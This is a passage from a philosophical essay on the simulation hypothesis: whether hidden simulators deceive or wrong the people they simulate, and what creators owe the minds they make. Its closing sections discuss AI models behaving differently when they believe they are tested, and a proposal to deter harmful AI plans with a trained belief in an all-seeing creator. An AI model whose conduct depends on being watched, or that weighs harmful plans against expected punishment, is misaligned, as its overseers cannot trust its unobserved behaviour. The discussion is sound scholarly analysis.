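The blogger Philosophy Bear discusses the nearest published argument, which is about whether our simulators could be good people, meaning only that they do not cause substantial harm without a strong enough justification. According to this "argument from deception", they could not, because a good simulator would not deceive us, and our world tends to make us think that it is not a simulation. Descartes similarly held that a benevolent God would not deceive us, as Susan Schneider recalls in *Illusory World Skepticism*.

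Philosophy Bear considers this argument fairly weak. Other things being equal, simulators would owe us the truth, but "even a relatively modest justification" would excuse them for withholding it. This makes sense if the harm is small, as Chalmers's view of simulations suggests. He argues that in a complete simulation Anna's table is a real table, though a digital one, and most of her everyday beliefs are true. She is wrong only about what her world is ultimately made of and where it came from. Schellenberg would add that she is missing a relationship with her maker, but if her maker is a teenage gamer, that relationship would not be the greatest good she could have.

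The deception would be much worse in a small simulation. Schwitzgebel describes one that contains a single city, whose inhabitants vanish when they cross its boundary and return with false memories of a trip. Another might have begun a few minutes ago, in which case Anna had no childhood and people she mourns never lived. A modest justification would not excuse deceiving her this badly. Chalmers replies that such fakes are hard to produce. If he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California, something had to generate Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation, and the obvious way is to simulate Schwitzgebel. This is a good reason to doubt that small simulations could last long, but it doesn't rule out very short ones.

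Philosophy Bear treats suffering as the more serious charge, and Schwitzgebel builds his case on it. He argues that our simulators either cannot prevent things like the Holocaust or prefer not to. He calls simulators who could not even have given Hitler a heart attack "pathetic". He thinks it more likely that anyone able to design a world could also adjust it, which would make our simulators cruel or grossly irresponsible. He grants that ours might be the best world they could make, but nobody would infer that from looking at it. He would rather we lived on a large, stable rock than in a simulation, because a child's death is worse when it results from murder or neglect than when it is an accident.

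Philosophy Bear raises the possibility that, if we live in a simulation, past horrors may not really have happened, but thinks we have little choice but to assume that events in a simulation happen broadly as they appear to. In any case, there is plenty of suffering in the present.

Suffering is stronger evidence against a simulator's decency than silence is, because it counts against any simulator who could prevent it, even one with no wish to meet Anna. But silence makes the suffering harder to excuse, as it does in God's case.

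### Excuses for silence

Simulators have some excuses for hiding that God does not, most obviously that disclosure would spoil an experiment. Greene points out that ancestor simulations would be very useful for research. To find out what caused the First World War, researchers could run a huge number of simulated histories, vary the starting conditions and look for trends. If the people in one of these histories learned the truth and began to act differently, the results would no longer show what would have happened in an unsimulated world. The exception is a simulation designed to study this kind of discovery. Greene uses this reasoning to warn physicists that a successful test of whether we live in a simulation might get us switched off, but it also gives a simulator a motive for keeping quiet.

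The experiment could presumably survive some suspicion. A blog essay, *Don’t Fear The Simulators* (2019), argues that simulators would expect the people they simulate to wonder about simulators, since every real civilisation probably does. A public announcement would be far more disruptive, but the simulators could tell Anna on her deathbed without affecting the results much. Philosophy Bear suggests that kind simulators might move people to a pleasant afterlife when they die. Once Anna was there, the experiment would give the simulators no reason to keep the secret from her.

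An all-knowing God could not justify staying hidden as part of an experiment, because God would already know the result. Some philosophers deny that there are facts about what free people would have done in other circumstances. If they are right, even God might have to wait and see what people do, though it is hard to imagine why God would need that information.

Simulators, unlike an all-powerful being, may also be unable to intervene. Schwitzgebel imagines one who launches the simulation and then either can only watch or wanders off. Such a simulator could perhaps have hidden a message in the laws of nature, but writing one that a hunter-gatherer could read would take extraordinary foresight. Or perhaps the only simulator who cares about Anna is a junior technician without the necessary permissions.

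Crummett suggests that the simulators may not know we are conscious. This is easy to believe, since philosophers in our own world disagree about whether a simulated brain would have experiences. Crummett thinks the simulators must still have known there was some chance that we would be conscious, which makes them reckless about our suffering. But their ignorance would make their silence more understandable, since they would have less reason to contact beings they didn't know were conscious. It couldn't explain an all-knowing God's silence, because such a God would know that we are conscious.

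Finally, Anna may have agreed to the silence. Dainton (2018), in *Natural evil*, imagines a 22nd-century child whose history lesson consists of living for a few hours as an ordinary person of the early 21st century, with no memory of her real life. If Anna is that child, telling her about the simulation would ruin the lesson. But this excuse doesn't cover someone whose whole life takes place inside the simulation, because she had no chance to agree beforehand. Philosophy Bear proposes that Anna's simulator might know she *would* have agreed if she had heard all the reasons. That would excuse the silence only if the reasons were good enough, and we don't know what they are.

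If human souls exist before birth, God could defend staying hidden by saying that people agreed to it. But an all-powerful being would also have to explain why Anna had to forget her agreement to get what she agreed to.

*Non-Identity Reasoning and the Hiddenness Argument* (Broadhurst 2025) develops a different excuse for God, which a simulator could also try. Particular people can come into existence only under certain circumstances. If our creator had spoken to everyone in antiquity, for example, history would have gone differently and Anna's parents would probably never have met. A creator who loves Anna in particular might therefore permit the nonbelief that led to her. This may explain the silence before her birth, but telling her now would not make her disappear. At most it would keep some future people from being born, and she would be losing the relationship for their sake.

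### An example with numbers

These excuses affect how much we can learn from silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 200 simulated worlds, half of them run by simulators who care about the inhabitants and half by simulators who are indifferent. Indifferent simulators stay silent in 95 of their 100 worlds. Caring ones stay silent in 50 of theirs. If Anna knows only that she lives in one of the silent worlds, the probability that her simulators care about her is

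50 / (50 + 95) ≈ 0.34

Before she took the silence into account, it was 0.5. Now suppose that caring simulators usually have a good excuse, so that they stay silent in 90 of their 100 worlds. The probability becomes

90 / (90 + 95) ≈ 0.49

and the silence has told her almost nothing. The more likely it is that a caring creator would have an excuse, the weaker the evidence. God cannot plead inability or ignorance, and can hardly plead an experiment, so silence should count more heavily against a loving God than against a caring simulator, unless the goods that philosophers say justify God's hiding make up the difference.

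Suffering could easily matter more than silence. Suppose that suffering like ours occurs in 90% of the silent worlds with indifferent simulators, but in only 10% of those with caring ones. Even if caring simulators stay silent in 90 worlds, on average only 9 of these contain such suffering, compared with 85.5 of the silent worlds with indifferent simulators. The probability that Anna's simulators care about her then falls to about 0.1.

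### A hidden God behind the simulators

Careless simulators might help someone who believes in God explain natural evil, the suffering that comes from things like disease and earthquakes and not from anyone's wrongdoing. In his "simulation solution", Dainton suggests that God made an underlying reality with far less of this suffering, and that free creatures there built our world. If so, the designers of our world are to blame for cancer, just as the designers of the *Grand Theft Auto* video games are to blame for the violence in them. Natural evil would be a wrong that free agents have done to us, and God may permit it for the same reason that God permits murder.

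Others attribute natural evil to demons or to the sin of Adam and Eve. Crummett argues that the simulation solution has advantages over both. For instance, animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before there were humans to sin, but our simulators would have existed before any of those animals. Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that theists who claim to know that God exists despite natural evil must accept that our universe is most likely a simulation and that God did not design it. He expects them to find this very unpalatable. *The Omission Theodicy* (2025) adds that the solution invites doubts about the external world and the past, and weakens the doctrine that God created our universe.

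In a footnote, Dainton says that the simulation solution also deals with divine hiddenness. God may be hidden in a troubling way only in our world, because of how the simulators designed it. Perhaps everyone in the underlying reality knows God well.

This does not help Anna. If she is conscious, she is a finite person whom God would love, whatever she is made of, and Schellenberg's argument requires only one such person. Dainton argues later in the same article that religious experience could still be evidence for God in a simulation, because God could "easily reveal his existence to us" if he chose, directly or through our experience of the world. But if God gives some people in the simulation these experiences, the simulators' design does not explain why Anna has none.

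The appeal to free will also explains hiddenness less well than it explains natural evils such as earthquakes. To rid our world of earthquakes, God would have to undo what the simulators chose to make, and if God always did that, their choices would hardly matter. But God could let Anna know that God exists without undoing anything they made.

A defender of the solution could say that God left it to the simulators to tell us about God, and they failed. *The Omission Theodicy*, which blames natural evil on angels or aliens who neglected to prevent it, suggests that God might delegate such tasks to give creatures real responsibility for how things turn out. But God could leave the simulators responsible for a great deal and still speak to Anna. Similarly, a father who learns that his daughter's boarding school has been throwing away his letters can telephone her and still respect the headmaster's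 freedom.

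## What creators owe the minds they make

We may one day be hidden creators ourselves. Suppose Anna lives in a simulation we run and doesn't know we exist. Whether we should tell her depends first on whether we owe her anything.

### Who counts

We owe Anna something for her own sake only if she has moral status, meaning that her interests matter in their own right. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers says that consciousness matters most for moral status. Shooting a character in a present-day video game is fine, because the simple program behind it is almost certainly not conscious. But if Anna is conscious as we are, she matters as we do, and it would be wrong to switch her off just because it suits us. Chalmers leaves open whether a being that reasons and plans without consciousness might deserve some respect too, though he would kill it rather than a conscious equivalent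 if he had to kill one of them.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, reach a similar conclusion without settling what moral status depends on. They argue that if Anna deserves less consideration than an ordinary human, some relevant difference between the two must explain why, and that some possible artificial minds would not differ from us in any relevant way. In their view, a mind's material doesn't matter in itself, because only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. They also imagine replacing a human brain bit by bit with artificial parts that contribute exactly the same to the person's psychology. No single replacement would take away any of the person's rights, so the wholly artificial person at the end has the same rights as the human at the start.

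Someone who thinks consciousness needs living neurons will say it would fade out along the way. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that some designs might lack consciousness, but their argument needs only one possible design that has it. Because we may not be able to tell which designs are conscious, they advise against building minds whose moral status is unclear. One objection to giving AI systems rights or legal personhood is that it could obscure human responsibility for what those systems do.

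### Does Anna owe us her existence?

Suppose you build a robot with a mind like a human's. It costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to keep. After a couple of years, you would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription, so you decide to switch the robot off. The robot protests that it deserves to go on existing as much as you do. You answer that it owes you its life and should be thankful for the time it has had.

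Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt. People sometimes defend eating humanely raised beef in the same way, since a steer that grazed happily for years would never have lived if the rancher had not planned to slaughter it. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure about the steer, but they reject the reasoning for minds like ours. They describe a couple whose son lives happily until his ninth birthday, when the couple decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him. Nobody else can easily take him, so they kill him painlessly. The parents argue that they would never have had him if they had known they would be paying until he was eighteen, and that he had eight good years.

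Almost everyone will find this monstrous. The parents reason that a short life is better for the boy than no life at all. That reasoning fails because he already exists on his ninth birthday, and his parents are then choosing between letting him go on living and having a boat.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that a maker owes more to the mind it made than to a stranger. Deliberately creating Anna puts us in a relationship with her that makes us responsible for her welfare. We probably also choose some of her features. If we set her normal level of happiness too low, we are responsible for her gloom in a way that we are not for a neighbour's. For many artificial minds, the closest everyday model for the maker is a parent, although some of these minds might have mature judgement from the first day. An employer usually owes too little to be a good model. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The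 Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, suggest that for some artificial life the right comparison may be a pet's owner.

Schwitzgebel and Garza prefer to compare the maker of simulated people to a god. They imagine a version of *The Sims* with conscious characters. Whoever runs the game can send disasters, raise the dead and adjust people's personalities, and so is a god to the characters in the sense that Schwitzgebel calls our own simulators gods. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that this person has a god's obligations, probably including a duty to make sure that nobody inside suffers needlessly. The comparison makes sense because someone with that much control has few excuses for allowing suffering. We would blame a mother who could delete her daughter's leukaemia and didn't, though we don't blame one who cannot cure it.

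### Is a life worth living enough?

Philosophy Bear imagines a simulator who defends herself against an angry inhabitant of her world. She asks whether he would rather never have existed, and he admits that he would not. She explains that she is running the simulation to find something out, and that she could not do so if everybody in it were blissful. If she spent her computing budget on blissful lives, she would lose her funding and nobody in the simulation would exist. She says she has made sure that every life in it is worth living, if necessary by adding an afterlife, and asks how she has wronged him. Philosophy Bear thinks that at least one coherent view of ethics supports her, so we cannot be sure that such a simulator is malign.

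Her defence is better than that of the boy's parents, because they could have kept him and gone without the boat, while she says she has no way to run a happier world. But this excuses only the suffering her project requires. If she could spare Anna a painful cancer without affecting the results or the budget, she can't excuse it by saying that Anna's life is worth living on the whole, any more than the parents can by pointing to the boy's eight good years. Philosophy Bear also mentions a lower standard, which requires only that humanity as a whole experience more good than bad. Someone whose own life is wretched could hardly accept that, since other people's happiness does nothing for her.

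Perhaps creators could compensate the simulated people they harm. In *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?*, Merali discusses this with Anders Sandberg, who writes about the ethics of simulations. Sandberg imagines researchers who simulate different health-care systems and find that the simulated patients have become conscious. One suggestion is to move the patients who fared badly to a pleasant simulation afterwards. But if a patient had Alzheimer's disease when she died, it is unclear which version of her should go, and Sandberg wonders whether we should resurrect copies of her from every point in her life. Even if we could compensate her, that would not show that the original treatment was acceptable, just as paying a stranger well does not show that we may break her leg.

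According to Sandberg, philosophers disagree about whether we should create such worlds at all. Some would forbid it if there is any chance that someone inside will suffer, while others would allow it as long as the happiness outweighs the suffering.

### Must we tell her?

Even if Anna's life is good and we have spared her all the suffering we could, we might still wrong her by keeping quiet. This report's own analysis considers four grounds for a duty of disclosure: love that seeks a relationship, honesty, respect for Anna's own choices, and her welfare. To test how strong each one is, suppose that we are decent but not perfectly loving, and that we are hiding because disclosure would spoil our research.

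Schellenberg's openness premise rests on the creator's love, so it loses most of its support if the creator is merely decent. Decent people do not owe everyone a relationship. Even if we are like Anna's parents, we can remain strangers to her without wronging her, as long as people inside the simulation love her. We think badly of a father who pays all the bills and never visits, but a child needs affection from somebody to grow up well, and Anna has a mother inside the simulation. A perfectly loving creator could not so easily put research ahead of knowing her.

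A decent creator owes Anna honesty. Still, most of us think lying is worse than keeping quiet, and Philosophy Bear may well be right that a modest justification would excuse a simulator's silence. Useful research is probably enough, but it is much less likely to excuse active deception, such as altering the data of Anna's physicists to cover up a glitch they had discovered in our program. The excuse also lasts only as long as the study. Psychologists who mislead volunteers are normally expected to tell them the truth afterwards, and we would owe Anna at least that.

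Respect for Anna's choices is the strongest of the four grounds. She is the subject of an experiment she never agreed to join, and she makes important decisions without facts she would surely want. She may spend her career studying the first seconds of her universe, although we never simulated them, or have a child without knowing that strangers can switch the child off. We would owe a say in this to any adult whose life depended on us, whether or not we loved them.

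We could ask for Anna's consent without ruining the study, which a psychologist sometimes cannot do. We could pause her world, tell her everything, ask if she is willing to carry on, and then return her to the moment before the pause with no memory of the conversation. The data would be unaffected, and we would not have to guess what she would have agreed to. If she refused, we would have to offer her a decent life somewhere else and accept the damage to the experiment.

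This procedure has problems. Anna cannot withdraw consent she has forgotten giving, though we could ask again every few years. Small children could not answer, and an adult might agree only because she was afraid of what we would do otherwise. But the procedure does mean that the needs of research alone cannot justify never asking, and that Anna could not infer from our silence that nobody had asked her. Likewise, if we have simulators, they may have asked each of us many times.

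Welfare can count for or against disclosure. Chalmers argues that deception can make a life worse even if the person never discovers it. Someone who wants a faithful partner and dies happily unaware of the partner's affairs has had a worse life than she thought. Chalmers says much the same about his own career if his success came from a script rather than the quality of his books. Anna's life might be worse if her achievements were scripted or nobody heard her mother's prayers. But telling her would not make the achievements her own, just as telling the betrayed woman would not make her partner faithful. Disclosure would help mainly if Anna could then do something about her situation.

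Disclosure could also do harm. Anna's mother might never recover from learning that she had been praying to a research group. If Anna is in pain, we can usually relieve it without revealing ourselves, and only very valuable research could justify leaving her in pain. Concern for welfare requires disclosure only when the knowledge itself would help, for example if Anna is dying in terror and we have an afterlife ready for her.

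### Would kindness to Anna be good news for us?

There may also be a self-interested reason to treat Anna well. Philosophy Bear derives one from evidential decision theory, on which you should choose the action that would lead you to expect the best outcome if you chose it. If we live in a simulation, its makers may well be descendants of a humanity like ours, or machines under their control, with roughly our values. The way we treat simulated people is then evidence of how our simulators treat the people they simulate, including us.

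Suppose, with invented numbers, that our simulators are equally likely to be kind or callous. If they are kind, there is a 90 percent chance that we, with our similar values, will treat Anna well. If they are callous, the chance is 20 percent. Once we have treated her well, the probability that our simulators are kind is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If we mistreat her, it is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

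An evidential decision theorist who wants kind simulators therefore has a reason to be kind to Anna, even without caring about her at all.

A causal decision theorist replies that we should choose actions for their effects. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that one gene makes people both enjoy smoking and develop lung cancer. Lighting a cigarette would then be evidence that you have the gene, but putting it out would not change your genes. In the same way, our simulators' character does not depend on what we do to Anna. A causal decision theorist can still be kind to her because she matters, or because our simulators might be watching and reward kindness. Neither reason requires treating our choice as evidence of what our simulators are like.

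Even on the evidential view, the numbers above probably exaggerate the effect, because we already know a lot about how people treat those in their power and one more example should not change our minds very much. In *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Facal (2024) is optimistic about that record. He thinks simulators would most probably care about the people they simulate, because humans have gradually extended moral concern to more beings. He argues that the evil in our world therefore makes it *less* likely that we live in a simulation.

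By the same argument, telling Anna about ourselves would be evidence that simulators like us tell their people too. But if we have simulators, they have not told us, at least not in a way that we remember, so our openness could be encouraging evidence only about what they will do later.

### What developers tell AI systems

AI developers do not hide their existence from their models, but they sometimes hide what situation a model is in. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly for its AI model Claude, Anthropic says it does not know whether Claude has moral status, but promises to tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation. Anthropic also says it cares about being honest with Claude, but is still working out how to balance honesty against other aims, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to create for real. It hopes at least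 to find ways to help Claude trust it "when it counts".

Like Philosophy Bear's, this position treats honesty as a real duty that a good enough reason can outweigh. Developers can reduce the conflict by telling a model that some situations will be staged, but not which ones, much as doctors tell volunteers in a drug trial that some of them will get a placebo. Anthropic already does some of this. It tells Claude that training environments can be hard to tell apart from real use, and it asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But volunteers in a trial can refuse to take part, and Anthropic acknowledges that its research raises the question of what sort of consent Claude can give.

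Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes giving AI systems a belief in an unseen creator. The proposal, called Simulation Theology, starts from evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. A model would learn to believe that our universe is a simulation and that its creator sees everything the AI does. In this worldview, the simulation exists so that the creator can use human lives to train minds for work elsewhere, as engineers train robots in simulated worlds. If humans died out or lost their freedom, the creator would have no more use for the simulation and might end it, and the AI with it.

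Habdank expresses the deterrent as a formula. Let p be the probability the AI gives to this worldview, q the probability that a harmful plan would lead the creator to intervene or end the simulation, L the value the AI places on the simulation's continuing, and G what it expects to gain from the plan. The plan is irrational whenever

pqL > G

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.01, q is 0.1 and L is 10,000. The expected loss is then 10, so a plan that would gain the AI 5 is not worth the risk.

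But a small probability of an enormous loss could be just as good a reason to obey a creator who wants something else. Habdank cites Robin Hanson's argument that people who might be in a simulation should, other things being equal, live more for today and care less about others. Simulation Theology avoids this result by specifying that the creator values free and varied human lives, but Habdank admits to choosing those values because they make harming humans bad for the AI. A capable AI might wonder why it should believe in this creator rather than Hanson's.

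In this worldview, the creator hides from *us* because the minds it is training will have to work where nobody can contact or supervise them, so their devotion must not depend on being watched. This resembles Hick's view that people need some distance from God to become good, and it has a similar weakness. A father who wants his daughter to behave well on her own can leave the room without keeping her from knowing that she has a father.

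Habdank also considers whether the worldview would be a "noble lie", a falsehood told for a good purpose. To avoid lying, developers would have to present it to the AI as a constructed hypothesis that might be false, publish it, and have the AI describe it truthfully to users who ask. This honesty may weaken the deterrent, since an AI that thinks the hypothesis is less likely has less to fear from it.

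Habdank has not trained the worldview into a model and reports no experimental results, so whether any of this would work is unknown. Habdank proposes comparing nine versions of the same model, including one taught the whole worldview, one taught only that an all-seeing observer exists, one taught an equally elaborate but irrelevant cosmology, and one taught the same commitments as plain rules. Habdank says developers should use the plain rules if they work just as well.
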